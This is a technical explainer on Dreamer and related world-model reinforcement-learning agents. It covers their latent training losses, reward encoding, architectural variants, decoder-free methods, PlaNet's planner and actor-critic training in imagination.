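### Training through random draws

The decoder and the reward head receive a drawn value of z, so their losses can reach the encoder only through the draw. Dreamer 2 and 3 implement the straight-through gradient in one line of code:

z = draw + probabilities − sg(probabilities).

If the probabilities are (0.95, 0.05) and the draw is "left", or (1, 0), the probabilities and their stopped copy cancel, so z is exactly (1, 0). The training step treats the draw and the stopped copy as constants, so the gradient passes only through the probabilities.

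Suppose the loss is 1 if the model continues with "left" and 4 if it continues with "right". Raising the probability of "left" then changes the average loss at a rate of −3. The straight-through method estimates this rate from the slope of the loss at "left", without evaluating "right". The estimate is −3 only if the loss changes linearly between the two values. Neural networks aren't linear, so the gradient is biased.

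Dreamer 3's 1% uniform mixture limits the divergence, which would otherwise be infinite if the prior gave zero probability to something that then happened. The probabilities of a two-valued latent stay between 0.005 and 0.995, so its divergence can't exceed about 5.2 nats. For a 64-valued latent, the limit is about 8.7 nats.

### Rewards of very different sizes

A point in Pong is worth 1, but other games give rewards in the hundreds or thousands. Under squared error, a reward of 1,000 that the model misses produces a gradient 1,000 times as large as a missed reward of 1, and training can become unstable. Dreamer 3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

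symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

The symlog function is close to x near zero, works for negative numbers and grows slowly. For example, symlog(1) is about 0.69 and symlog(1,000) is about 6.9. Its inverse, symexp(x) = sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1), converts the network's output back to the original units. When observations are lists of numbers, such as joint positions, Dreamer 3 applies symlog to the encoder's inputs and the decoder's targets.

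Squared error on the symlog scale gives the wrong average when the reward is uncertain. Suppose a situation leads to a reward of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability. The expected reward is 500, but the best single prediction on the symlog scale is halfway between 0 and 6.9, which converts back to about 31.

The reward head predicts a probability distribution over a fixed set of values, called bins, that run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about ±485 million. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. A reward usually falls between two bins, so the training target, called twohot, divides a total weight of 1 between them, with more weight on the nearer one.

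If the bins are one unit apart on the symlog scale, a reward of 1 falls between the bins at 0 and symexp(1) = 1.718. The upper bin gets a weight of 1/1.718 = 0.582 and the lower one gets 0.418. The weighted average is 0.582 × 1.718 + 0.418 × 0 = 1, so the encoding preserves the reward exactly. A reward of 1,000 falls between the bins at 402.4 and 1,095.6, which get weights of 0.138 and 0.862 respectively.

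Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target weights on the reward bins and the predicted probabilities. This loss depends on the probabilities but not on the values of the bins, so a reward of 1,000 produces gradients of the same size as a reward of 1. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, the network learns to put half its probability near 0 and half around 1,000, which gives a weighted average of 500. The weights of the head's output layer start at zero, which makes all bins equally likely, and because the bins are symmetric, the untrained head predicts a reward of zero. Hafner and colleagues found that randomly initialised heads could predict large rewards at the start, which delayed learning.

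### Why training looks only one step ahead

All these losses compare the prior with the posterior after a single step. During training, the memory hₜ that the prior uses is computed from samples that the encoder drew using the real frames. In an imagined rollout, the input from the second step onward is one of the prior's own samples. Gradients flow back through h over many steps, but never through a chain of samples from the prior.

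If every one-step forecast were exactly right, applying the prior repeatedly would give the right forecast at any distance. But Hafner and colleagues point out in the PlaNet paper that when a model has limited capacity, the version that is best at one-step forecasts is generally not the best at forecasting many steps ahead.

A small model may have no single parameter setting that is best for predicting both one step and five steps ahead. Suppose a ball always spends exactly five steps in the left half and then five in the right, and the model's only input is the half the ball is in now. Its best forecast for the next step is a probability of 0.8 that the ball stays in the same half. Applying this forecast five times gives a probability of 0.54 for the same half, but the ball is certain to be in the other one. A model that predicted a switch at every step would always be right five steps ahead,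 but it would be wrong about the next step four times out of five.

Latent overshooting, which the same paper introduced, trains the prior on longer forecasts as well. It starts from the posterior at an earlier step t − d, applies the prior repeatedly up to step t with no frames in between, and compares the resulting forecast with the posterior at step t. The single divergence in the bound becomes an average over all distances up to a maximum D:

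(1/D) Σ_d β_d E[ KL( posterior at t ‖ prior at t, rolled forward from t − d ) ].

The weights β_d set how much each prediction distance d contributes to the loss, and the d = 1 term is the ordinary one-step term. For longer distances, a stop-gradient keeps the posterior fixed, so training moves the forecasts towards this more informed estimate. The comparison takes place in latent space, so the model doesn't have to decode an image for every forecast, which would usually take too much computation.

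An earlier version of PlaNet used latent overshooting, but Hafner and colleagues found it unnecessary and left it out of the final agent. In their comparison, it slightly reduced the RSSM's performance but substantially improved that of the DRNN, a design with a sequence of random states between two recurrent networks. Hafner and colleagues don't explain why the effects differed. Memory may be part of the reason, since an RSSM could solve the five-step example by counting steps in h, but the DRNN has recurrent networks too.

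The comparison measured the score of an agent that planned 12 steps ahead and received a new frame after every action, so the result might be different for forecasts 50 steps ahead. The three Dreamer agents with an RSSM kept the one-step objective.

### Which signals shape the latent state

The loss has terms for frames, which any recording provides, and for rewards, which exist only when there is a task. In Dreamer 3, the critic provides a third training signal. The critic learns mainly from imagined rollouts, but an additional loss with a weight of 0.3 trains it on replayed experience. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the guide to an open-source implementation, explains that this loss also trains the RSSM, because its gradient flows into the latent states that the critic takes as input. The world model is therefore not completely separate from the networks that learn behaviour.

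To see which training signals matter, Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of Dreamer 3 on the same 14 tasks. One version blocked reward and value gradients from reaching the latent state, and the other blocked reconstruction gradients. They found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. In the preprint, they add that reward and value gradients further improved performance on some of the tasks.

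The Dreamer 2 paper has results from a similar experiment on 55 Atari games. The score is the fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game and then averaged across games.

| Version of Dreamer 2 | Average score | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 0.25 | – |
| No reward gradients to the latent state | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image gradients to the latent state | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

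The agent learned almost nothing without image gradients, while removing reward gradients made little difference on average. Removing reward gradients did improve results on 15 games, and Hafner and colleagues suggest this may be because the latent state becomes less specific to rewards already experienced and so generalises better.

At equal weights, the reward loss has little influence on training because it concerns one number, while the image loss adds up thousands of pixel errors. These results therefore don't show that a world model can learn little from rewards. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, measured the reward loss in Dreamer 2 at about a hundredth of the image loss. When they raised its weight from 1 to 10 and 100 on three simulated robot-arm tasks, the agents learned considerably faster.

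Dreamer 2 was also trained on a fixed set of recordings in which the arm has to pull up a lever. In one example, the arm failed to lift the lever, but the model with the standard reward weight predicted that the lever moved with the arm and also predicted the wrong reward. With a reward weight of 100, the model got this right. The latent states of the reweighted models also allowed a more accurate reconstruction of the simulator's true state.

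Ma and colleagues agree with Hafner and colleagues that rewards can't replace images. When they removed the image loss, the agents did worse and their results varied widely. Their method automatically adjusts the weights of the image and reward losses so that neither dominates, and it raised success rates or returns on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. The ablations and the reweighting experiments are compatible because removing a weak reward signal does little harm, while strengthening it can improve the model where training on images alone leads it to mispredict the arm's effect on the lever.

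### What this implies for training without a task

Without a task, the reward term and the critic's replay loss disappear. The image and continuation terms and both divergences remain, and they need only frames, actions and the ends of episodes. Since reconstruction provides most of the useful signal, a model trained this way should keep most of what makes Dreamer's latent state useful. *DreamFormer* is trained this way, with no reward head. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future versions of Dreamer could also pretrain on data without rewards.

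The ablations support this only in part. Cutting the reward gradient changed how the model learned from its recordings, but the recordings still came from a policy trained to earn rewards, and an agent without a task would collect different data.

Keller and colleagues trained Dreamer 3's world model without reward gradients or the critic's replay loss. The training data came from exploration policies that pursued goals such as finding states the model predicts badly. A separate reward head learned the task's rewards without affecting the latent state, and a new policy then learned the task inside the model. On 25 simulated control tasks with joint readings as input, many of the exploration methods matched an agent trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a survival game in which the agent sees images, gathers materials and crafts tools, the best exploration method reached 51% of the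 task-trained agent's score.

The shortfall in Craftax could come from the missing reward gradients or from data that never reached the later stages of the game, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The lever and one-pixel ball examples suggest that missing gradients would matter most for small objects that decide the outcome of a task, since a model trained without rewards has no second signal to make its latent state represent them.

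## Dreamer without the recurrent core or without image reconstruction

The RSSM has to fit its entire memory into one vector, and researchers have tried to fix this by replacing the recurrent network. Its image loss also gives small objects little weight, which they have tried to fix by dropping the decoder. The two changes are independent, and most newer models include only one.

### Transformers and state-space models in place of the GRU

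A GRU computes hₜ from hₜ₋₁, so a training sequence of 64 steps takes 64 updates, one after another. A transformer keeps the earlier latent states and actions as a list, and an operation called attention forms a weighted mixture of the entries. Dongare, Kharel and colleagues (2025), in *TransDreamerV3*, write the new sequence model as

hₜ = f(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

In the transformer version, no h depends on an earlier h, so training can compute all 64 values of h at once if it already has every z. The RSSM's posterior q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) needs hₜ to produce zₜ, so the transformer version replaces it with q(zₜ | xₜ), which uses only the current frame. As in Ha and Schmidhuber's model, only h can then hold the ball's velocity. Dongare and colleagues cite tests of TransDreamer, a transformer version from 2021, in which an agent with the simpler posterior did about as well as the original.

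The other gain is better memory, since a transformer can directly retrieve an event from 50 steps ago, while a GRU has to preserve it through 50 updates. STORM (2023) and TWISTER (2025) also use transformers, and TWISTER adds a loss that trains the model to recognise future latent states.

Structured state-space models, such as S4WM (2023) and R2I (2024), keep a recurrent state s but make its update linear:

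sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B uₜ,

where u contains the last z and action, and A and B are learned matrices. Two steps combine into s₂ = A²s₀ + ABu₁ + Bu₂, and longer stretches combine in the same way, so the steps can run in parallel during training. Nonlinear layers between these updates let the model represent more complicated dynamics.

During imagination, every design must run one step at a time, because each step depends on the z sampled at the previous step. At each step, a GRU or a state-space model reads a state of fixed size, while a transformer reads a history that grows until it fills the context. Dreamer 3 starts a rollout from each of the 1,024 states in a training batch, and a transformer would need a stored history for each rollout. Dongare and colleagues allow only three rollouts per training sequence, and Dreamer 4 starts only one, partly to save memory.

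### Memory in a maze

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) compares the three designs on Memory Maze. The agent walks through a random 3D maze and gets one point each time it reaches an object of the requested colour, so remembering where the objects are helps it score. The table gives average scores after 100 million steps of training.

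| Maze size | Human player | Dreamer 3 (GRU) | TWISTER (transformer) | R2I (state-space) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 26.4 | 32.7 | 28.2 | 32.5 |
| 11×11 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 45.9 |
| 13×13 | 55.5 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 45.9 |
| 15×15 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.1 | 20.3 |

The GRU matches the best model in the smallest maze but falls far behind in the largest. TWISTER does worst in the smallest maze, as it did in the smaller mazes of a simplified 2D version of the task. Burchi and colleagues suspect that it struggles in the 2D mazes because attention has no built-in preference for recent events and has to learn what to select.

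The prediction tests give a different ranking. On 100 unseen 64-frame sequences from the largest maze, Dreamer 3 predicted images most accurately, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.0 decibels, against 24.6 for TWISTER and 21.1 for R2I. R2I's figure corresponds to about two and a half times Dreamer 3's squared error, although R2I's agent scored more than three times as high. If the sequences came from each agent's own play, part of this gap may arise because Dreamer 3's sequences were easier to predict, since an agent that rarely finds anything may also move around less. Even so, an agent's score in the maze is a poor basis for choosing a predictor.

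Burchi and colleagues also improved memory without changing the architecture. Their agent keeps training its world model and policy during the test episode, so the weights come to store the maze's layout. In the 2D version of the largest maze, this raised Dreamer 3's score from 46 to 185 and its image accuracy from 10.3 to 16.3 decibels. The same amount of extra training on old data alone left the score at 47. In the 3D maze, Dreamer 3 improved only from 6.0 to 7.9. The method can't be used with a frozen world model.

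The 2D experiment also gives a rough idea of speed. With this extra training, one episode took 0.31 hours with Dreamer 3, 0.25 with TWISTER and 0.06 with R2I. These times include training, imagined rollouts and play, so they don't show how much slower a transformer's rollouts are.

### How Dreamer 4 predicts a frame

Dreamer 4 departs further from the RSSM, with no h, no sampled z and no KL loss between a prior and a posterior. Hafner and colleagues argue that the earlier models were fast and accurate in narrow environments but could not fit complex real-world data. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, ten times as many as the standard Dreamer 3. Its tokenizer has 400 million of them and its dynamics model has 1.6 billion.

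The tokenizer turns each video frame into a list of continuous vectors, called tokens. It learns by masked autoencoding. The encoder receives the frame as small patches, with a random share of them (from none to 90%) blanked out, and the decoder reconstructs the whole frame. The loss is squared pixel error plus a smaller term that compares the features a vision network extracts from the original and reconstructed frames. Hafner and colleagues found that masking made the generated videos more spatially consistent. The tokenizer is frozen after this training, so the dynamics model, unlike an RSSM, can't change the tokens to make them easier to predict.

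The dynamics model is a transformer that generates the next frame's tokens by removing noise. In training, it receives a mixture of a clean code z¹ and random noise z⁰,

z^τ = (1 − τ) z⁰ + τ z¹,

along with the earlier frames and actions, and estimates the clean code. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and makes four passes. Each pass produces an estimate ẑ and moves the current code towards it:

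z ← z + ¼ (ẑ − z) / (1 − τ), with τ = 0, ¼, ½ and ¾.

The code therefore moves a quarter of the remaining distance to the estimate, then a third, then half, then all of it. If one number starts at −0.6 and every estimate is 1, it moves to −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. In practice, the estimate changes between passes. When a ball could bounce either up or down, different starting noise can lead to different bounces, so the noise has the same role as sampling z in an RSSM.

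Models of this kind usually need many more passes. With 64 passes, Hafner and colleagues' baseline generated 0.8 frames a second. Cutting the number of passes to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but also raised the Fréchet video distance, a measure of how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones, from 306 to 875. To fix this, they gave the network the step size as an input and trained each large step to match the result of two half-sized ones, which brought the distance back to 329 with no loss of speed. Further changes, such as using information from earlier frames in only one layer out of four, reduced the distance to 57 and raised the speed to 21 frames a second on a single H100 graphics processor, compared with 20 for Minecraft itself.

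These distances measure whether the videos look like Minecraft, but not whether a given action sequence leads to the right future. The test generated videos without starting frames and compared them as a group with held-out recordings, so a plausible but wrong response to an action might not increase the distances.

The model's context is 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. Hafner and colleagues list short memory as one of its main failings, along with inventory items that are unclear or change over time. An RSSM has no such fixed cut-off, but the maze results show that a GRU can also fail to use old information.

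### Three training phases and a diamond

In the first phase, world-model pretraining, the tokenizer learns from video, then the dynamics model learns from the tokenized video and the recorded actions. A learned placeholder replaces any missing actions.

Agent finetuning adds a policy head and a reward head to the transformer and trains them to predict the recorded actions and rewards for a given task, while training on the video-prediction loss continues. The task is supplied through extra tokens that can attend to the model's other tokens, but the other tokens can't attend to them. If they could, the model might predict success just because it was given the goal.

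Imagination training freezes the transformer and updates only the policy head and a new value head. The policy picks actions in rollouts that start from recorded situations, and the value head estimates the reward beyond the end of each rollout. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of itself from the previous phase, which also keeps it close to how people play.

Hafner and colleagues used this recipe to train Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without access to the game. They tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a random world with an empty inventory and a fixed sequence of task prompts leading towards diamonds. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven episodes (0.7%), so the true rate could plausibly be between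 about 0.3% and 1.4%.

The most useful comparison for judging the world model is between Dreamer 4's policy before and after imagination training. Training inside the frozen model improved the policy, with larger gains on harder items. The model's predictions must therefore have contained useful information that imitation had not extracted from the recordings. But because the policy stayed close to human play, we learn little about how the model predicts when actions are very different from that.

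### Why drop the image decoder?

Dreamer 4, TransDreamerV3 and STORM still learn their codes by reconstructing images. *Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) describes a failure of this approach called object vanishing, in which small or thin objects disappear from the reconstruction or appear in the wrong place. The cause is the same as in the one-pixel ball example. With the squared-error loss used there, leaving out the ball adds 1.5 nats to the loss, while an error of 0.02 in every colour value of the image adds about 2.5. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by slightly improving the background's shade than by including the ball.

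The decoder also takes time to train, although neither a planner nor a policy needs its pictures. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removed it from Dreamer 3 and kept the RSSM. On a simulated walking task, this model trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for their own version of Dreamer 3 and 6.6 for the official one.

The R2-Dreamer paper tests the effect on small objects with five control tasks whose important parts are shrunk. In one, the ball that the agent has to swing into a cup is a twelfth of its normal size. R2-Dreamer did substantially better than Dreamer 3 on these tasks, and about as well on 20 tasks with objects of normal size.

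### What stops the code from collapsing

Without a decoder, little keeps the model from giving every frame the same code. Sparse rewards discourage this only weakly, so each decoder-free method needs another safeguard.

**Contrastive learning** makes the model pick out the right frame from a batch. In Dreaming, a score s measures how well a latent state z matches an image x, and the loss is

−ln [ exp s(z, x) / Σ exp s(z, x′) ],

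where the sum runs over all the images in the batch. If every frame had the same code, the model could only guess, and with 1,000 images the loss would be ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. To tell apart two Pong frames that differ only in the position of the ball, the code has to include the ball. But if the frames also show different scores, the model can use those instead. Okada and Taniguchi added random cropping, to make superficial matches harder, and a simple linear model that predicts up to three steps ahead, to keep the codes of neighbouring frames close together. They report better scores than Dreamer on five difficult robotics tasks where it suffered from object vanishing.

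**Reward and value prediction** lets the latent state leave out anything that doesn't help with the task. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) train the latent state to predict rewards, the end of the episode and the value, meaning the expected future reward. Another head predicts which action led from the previous state to the current frame. They found that batch normalization was crucial to prevent collapse. It rescales features across the batch, which amplifies any remaining differences between frames. MuDreamer performed better than Dreamer 3 when real-world videos replaced the background of control tasks.

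MuDreamer's approach is a poor fit for a model without a task, because removing rewards and values leaves the action as the main training signal. In Pong, the agent's action can be inferred from the movement of its own paddle, so training the model to predict the action does little to make it represent the ball.

**Joint-embedding models** predict the next frame's code (the encoder's output) instead of the frame itself. LeWorldModel (2026) learns this way from recordings without rewards. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) describes the loss as the squared error of the predicted code plus a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the codes in a batch towards a Gaussian distribution. The penalty rules out giving every frame the same code, because identical codes have no spread.

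Gao and Xu's model predicts the result of the first k actions directly from the current code, for every k up to the planning horizon, so it doesn't feed its predictions back in. Its error grew considerably more slowly with distance than LeWorldModel's. When a planner used each model to reach goals given as images, Gao and Xu's averaged 90.5% success over four tasks, compared with 85.8% for LeWorldModel, and planning took 16.1 seconds instead of 33.7. Dreamer 3 was not part of this comparison. As formulated, the model also computes its starting code from a single image, which in Pong would leave out the ball's velocity.

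Several joint-embedding methods keep the RSSM. R2-Dreamer compares the encoder's output with a projection of the latent state at the same time step, using the loss

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch, between feature i of one and feature j of the other. The first term requires matching features to vary together, which a constant feature can't do. The second discourages different features from repeating the same information. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which applies the same kind of loss to the next frame and adds a small transformer to make the prediction.

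*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) predicts the next frame's code from the recurrent state h. The encoder could satisfy this loss by giving every frame the same code, so the method relies on two training choices to avoid that. A stop-gradient keeps the target from moving towards the prediction, and a higher learning rate for the predictor lets it keep up with changes in the encoder.

### How the decoder-free versions compare with Dreamer 3

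Hauri and Zenke tested Dreamer-CDP on Crafter, a simple 2D game modelled on Minecraft, using a million steps of experience. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. The results for Dreamer 3 and for DreamerPro, an older decoder-free method, come from earlier publications.

| Model | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 9.8 |
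| MuDreamer | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% | – |

Dreamer-CDP does better on one measure and worse on the other, and the difference in score could be due to chance (p = 0.10), so it is fair to call the two equal. Dreamer-CDP's score fell to 3.2% without the new prediction loss but was still 12.7% without reward gradients, so it might work better than MuDreamer when trained without a task.

Bredis and colleagues found a clearer advantage in first-person 3D rooms where the agent has to remember what it has come across. With 12 million parameters per model, NE-Dreamer beat Dreamer 3 and R2-Dreamer on all four tasks. It roughly matched them on standard control tasks. Most of the gain in the 3D rooms disappeared when the researchers removed the transformer or made it match the current frame instead of the next one. They leave open whether the method can work as well as reconstruction where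 fine visual detail matters.

In the comparison closest to training without a task, Keller and colleagues ran exploration experiments with Dreamer 3, which reconstructs its inputs, and two decoder-free models, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. Dreamer 3 generally did best, both on the control tasks with joint readings and in Craftax. However, R2-Dreamer transferred well from standing to walking and running when it received joint readings, and both decoder-free models did better in Craftax with exploration methods that try to learn distinct skills. The three models also differ in their extra networks and loss weights, so the decoder may not explain the whole difference.

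I would put more weight on this result than on the Crafter scores because it separates the experience from the task. But all of these comparisons measure how well an agent acts, so they don't show which model best predicts the next 50 frames.

### Checking predictions that have no pictures

A decoder turns a rollout into images, so a person can see errors such as a ball passing through a paddle. Without a decoder, a prediction is a list of numbers with no agreed meaning, and its error is hard to compare between models. If one model's codes are half as large as another's but otherwise identical, its squared error will be a quarter as large, although it predicts no better.

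To show what a model trained without image reconstruction predicts, researchers often train a separate decoder that has no influence on the model. Burchi and Timofte use one to show MuDreamer's predictions for 59 steps after five real frames. Bredis and colleagues train theirs after freezing the model, and find that objects stay visible in NE-Dreamer's reconstructions but fade in and out in those of Dreamer 3 and R2-Dreamer.

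Such pictures can misrepresent what the latent state contains. A decoder trained on pixel error can leave out a small ball even if the latent state contains its position, for the same reason that the original loss gives it little weight. It can also fill in a typical background that the latent state doesn't specify. For Pong, a more direct test would be to train a small network to predict the ball's coordinates from the latent state and compare its predictions with the coordinates in the game's memory.

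### Where the RSSM is still the choice

R2-Dreamer, NE-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP change how the model learns its latent state from images but keep the recurrent core. Hauri and Zenke regard recurrence as essential when a single observation doesn't show the full state. Keller and colleagues chose Dreamer 3 as their common base because it works on many tasks with one configuration.

Compute matters too. Hauri and Zenke trained each model on a single V100, an older graphics processor, while Hafner and colleagues used 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips for Dreamer 4. That scale makes sense for Minecraft, where the model has to represent hundreds of items and widely varied landscapes. The state of a game like Pong comes down to about six numbers, so an RSSM has plenty of capacity for it. Its rollouts also take little compute, and its decoder lets us check where it places the ball.

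## How planners and policies use the model

An RSSM predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions, but a separate planner or policy has to choose the actions. PlaNet uses a planner that searches with the model before every move, while the Dreamer agents use the model to train a policy in advance.

### Searching with the cross-entropy method

Hafner and colleagues built PlaNet for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous numbers such as the force on a joint. Its planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which finds a good action sequence by repeated guessing. It keeps a separate Gaussian distribution for each of these numbers at each future step, starting with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decision then takes five steps:

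1. Draw 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions each.
2. Roll each candidate forward from the current latent state, using the prior, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the 100 candidates with the highest totals.
4. Refit the Gaussians to those 100.
5. Go back to step 1, for 10 rounds in all.

The agent executes the mean of the final distribution for the first action and discards the rest of the plan. When the next frame arrives, the search starts again from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so it doesn't get stuck near the old plan.

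Suppose only one number matters and the model predicts the highest reward for a push of 0.8. In the first round, the best 100 of 1,000 candidates lie between about 0.63 and 0.97. The refitted Gaussian then has a mean near 0.8 and a spread of about 0.09, and the second round narrows the spread to less than 0.01. Real plans converge more slowly, because the planner must choose 72 numbers for a robot with six joints and can judge them only by their total predicted reward. Even so, this refinement did better than picking the best of 1,000 random sequences on all six of PlaNet's test tasks.

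Each decision takes 12 × 1,000 × 10 = 120,000 latent steps. An episode of the walking task has 500 decisions, so it takes 60 million latent steps.

### What PlaNet achieved without a policy network

PlaNet chooses its actions by search, without a policy network or critic. The table compares its scores with those of D4PG, a leading agent of the time that learned a policy from experience without a world model. The last column shows the scores of the same CEM planner when it uses the true simulator instead of the learned model. The maximum score is 1,000.

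| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | CEM in the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 967 | 964 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Cup catch | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

Coming this close to D4PG with a hundredth of the episodes was remarkable in 2019. The last column is more useful for judging the world model, because the gap between it and PlaNet's score is an estimate of how much the model's errors lowered the score. PlaNet averaged 816 and the planner with the simulator averaged 880, so the errors lowered the score by about 7%. The planner mainly needs a good ranking of plans, so this doesn't mean the predictions were 93% accurate.

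The planner's search can limit performance even with a perfect model. On the cheetah task, Hafner and colleagues tried many planner settings in the true simulator and got scores from 132 to 837. A horizon of six steps was too short, and about eight was best. Much longer horizons did worse because there were more sequences to search.

### The limits of a fixed plan

PlaNet scores each candidate action sequence on a single sampled future. A game in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows when this could go wrong. The agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0.

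The plan "visit, then hug" is worth 0.25 on average. If 250 of the 1,000 candidates are copies of it, and each is scored on one sampled future, about 125 will meet the teddy and score 1. Those are enough to fill all 100 top places, so the planner goes to the forest. Even if it then runs from every grizzly, it will average only 0.5. Hafner and colleagues found that one future per candidate was enough, which makes sense for robot simulators with deterministic physics.

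Averaging over many futures would remove the luck, but the planner would still undervalue the forest. If staying at home gave a reward of 0.4, the planner would stay there, because the best fixed plan for the forest is worth only 0.25. An agent that looks at the bear before deciding would get 0.5. A fixed sequence of actions can't express "hug only if it is the teddy", but a policy can, because it chooses each action after seeing the latest state.

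### Training an actor on imagined rollouts

Dreamer's model processes a sequence of recorded experience and produces a latent state for each frame. Each of these states starts an imagined rollout of 15 steps. At each step, the actor takes {h, z} as input and outputs a probability for each action, the agent samples an action, and the model predicts the next state. In Dreamer 3, a batch has 1,024 starting states, so each training update uses 15,360 imagined steps. A single PlaNet decision takes as many latent steps as about eight of these updates.

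The actor needs to know how good each action turned out to be, including rewards that would come after the rollout ends. For this, Dreamer combines the predicted rewards r with the critic's estimates v in a quantity known as the λ-return. In the form that Hafner and colleagues use for Dreamer 2, with Dreamer 3's continuation flag c, it is

R^λₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ R^λₜ₊₁ ].

The calculation runs backwards from the last imagined state, where the λ-return is the critic's estimate. If the model predicts that the episode ends, c is 0 and later rewards don't count toward the return.

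Take a short rollout in Pong, with λ = 0.95 and the discount γ set to 1 for simplicity. The opponent misses at the second step, so r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. The critic had given the second state a value of only 0.3, and it gives the third state, where a new ball comes into play, a value of 0. Then

R^λ₃ = 0, R^λ₂ = 1 + 0 = 1, and R^λ₁ = 0 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.965.

With λ = 0, the first state's return would be 0.3, the critic's old estimate. With λ = 1, it would be 1, based on the rollout alone. In a 15-step rollout with λ = 0.95, about half of the weight goes to the estimate that uses every predicted reward and adds the critic's value only at the end.

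The critic learns by moving its estimate for each state towards the λ-return. Dreamer 1 and 2 minimise the squared difference. Dreamer 3's critic predicts a probability distribution over returns, using the same kind of bins as the reward head, and maximises the probability of the λ-return:

L_critic = − Σₜ ln p(R^λₜ | sₜ), where sₜ = {hₜ, zₜ}.

Because these targets depend on the critic's own output, its errors can enter the targets and grow. Dreamer 3 therefore also trains the critic to stay close to the predictions of a copy whose weights are a slowly changing average of the critic's past weights.

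With Dreamer 3's discount factor of 0.997 and a constant reward at every step, only about 4% of the return falls within a 15-step rollout, and the critic estimates the rest. The model therefore never has to predict hundreds of steps ahead in one rollout, but small reward errors can add up through the critic. If the reward head overestimates the reward by 0.003 at every step in some situation, and the policy can stay there indefinitely, the value of that situation rises by about 1, the same as the reward for winning a point in Pong.

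### Two ways to update the actor

Dreamer 1 differentiates the λ-return with respect to the actions. The return depends on the predicted rewards and values, which depend on the imagined states, which depend on the actions. Differentiable neural networks make these predictions, so the chain rule can be used to calculate how a small change in each action would change the return.

Suppose a paddle is at height 0, an action a moves it to 0.5a, and the predicted return is −(height − 1)² because the ball will arrive at height 1. At a = 0, the slope of the return with respect to a is 1, so the gradient update increases a. One rollout is enough to find the right direction. However, the method needs accurate slopes as well as accurate predictions. A model could predict the correct heights for the actions in its data and still be wrong about how small changes in those actions affect the height.

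Dreamer 3 uses Reinforce, an older method that needs only the outcomes. It makes an action more likely if the λ-return was higher than the critic expected and less likely if it was lower. The loss in Hafner and colleagues' paper on Dreamer 3 amounts to

L_actor = − Σₜ [ sg(Aₜ) ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H(π) ], with Aₜ = (R^λₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S).

Here π is the actor's probability for the action. In the Pong example, if the critic had valued the first state at 0.4, the difference would be 0.965 − 0.4 = 0.565, and the update would make the first action more likely. S is the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by S keeps large returns from outweighing the second term, but returns with a range below 1 aren't rescaled, because that would amplify noise when rewards are rare. H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions.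 The entropy term has a small weight, η = 0.0003, and encourages the actor to keep trying alternatives.

Reinforce gives noisy updates, but they are correct on average for returns inside the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the ball bounces back from empty space, Reinforce will train the actor to rely on that bounce. In Dreamer 2, which has categorical latents, gradients through the model are less noisy but biased. Hafner and colleagues compared the two methods in Dreamer 2 and found that Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari, while gradients through the model worked substantially better for continuous control. Dreamer 3 uses Reinforce for both.

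### Dreamer 1 against PlaNet, and the horizon experiment

After 5 million simulator steps each, Dreamer 1 averaged 823 on the 20 visual control tasks and PlaNet averaged 332. Hafner and colleagues report an average of 786 for D4PG after 100 million steps. Dreamer took about three hours per million steps, while PlaNet, which constantly searches for actions, took 11.

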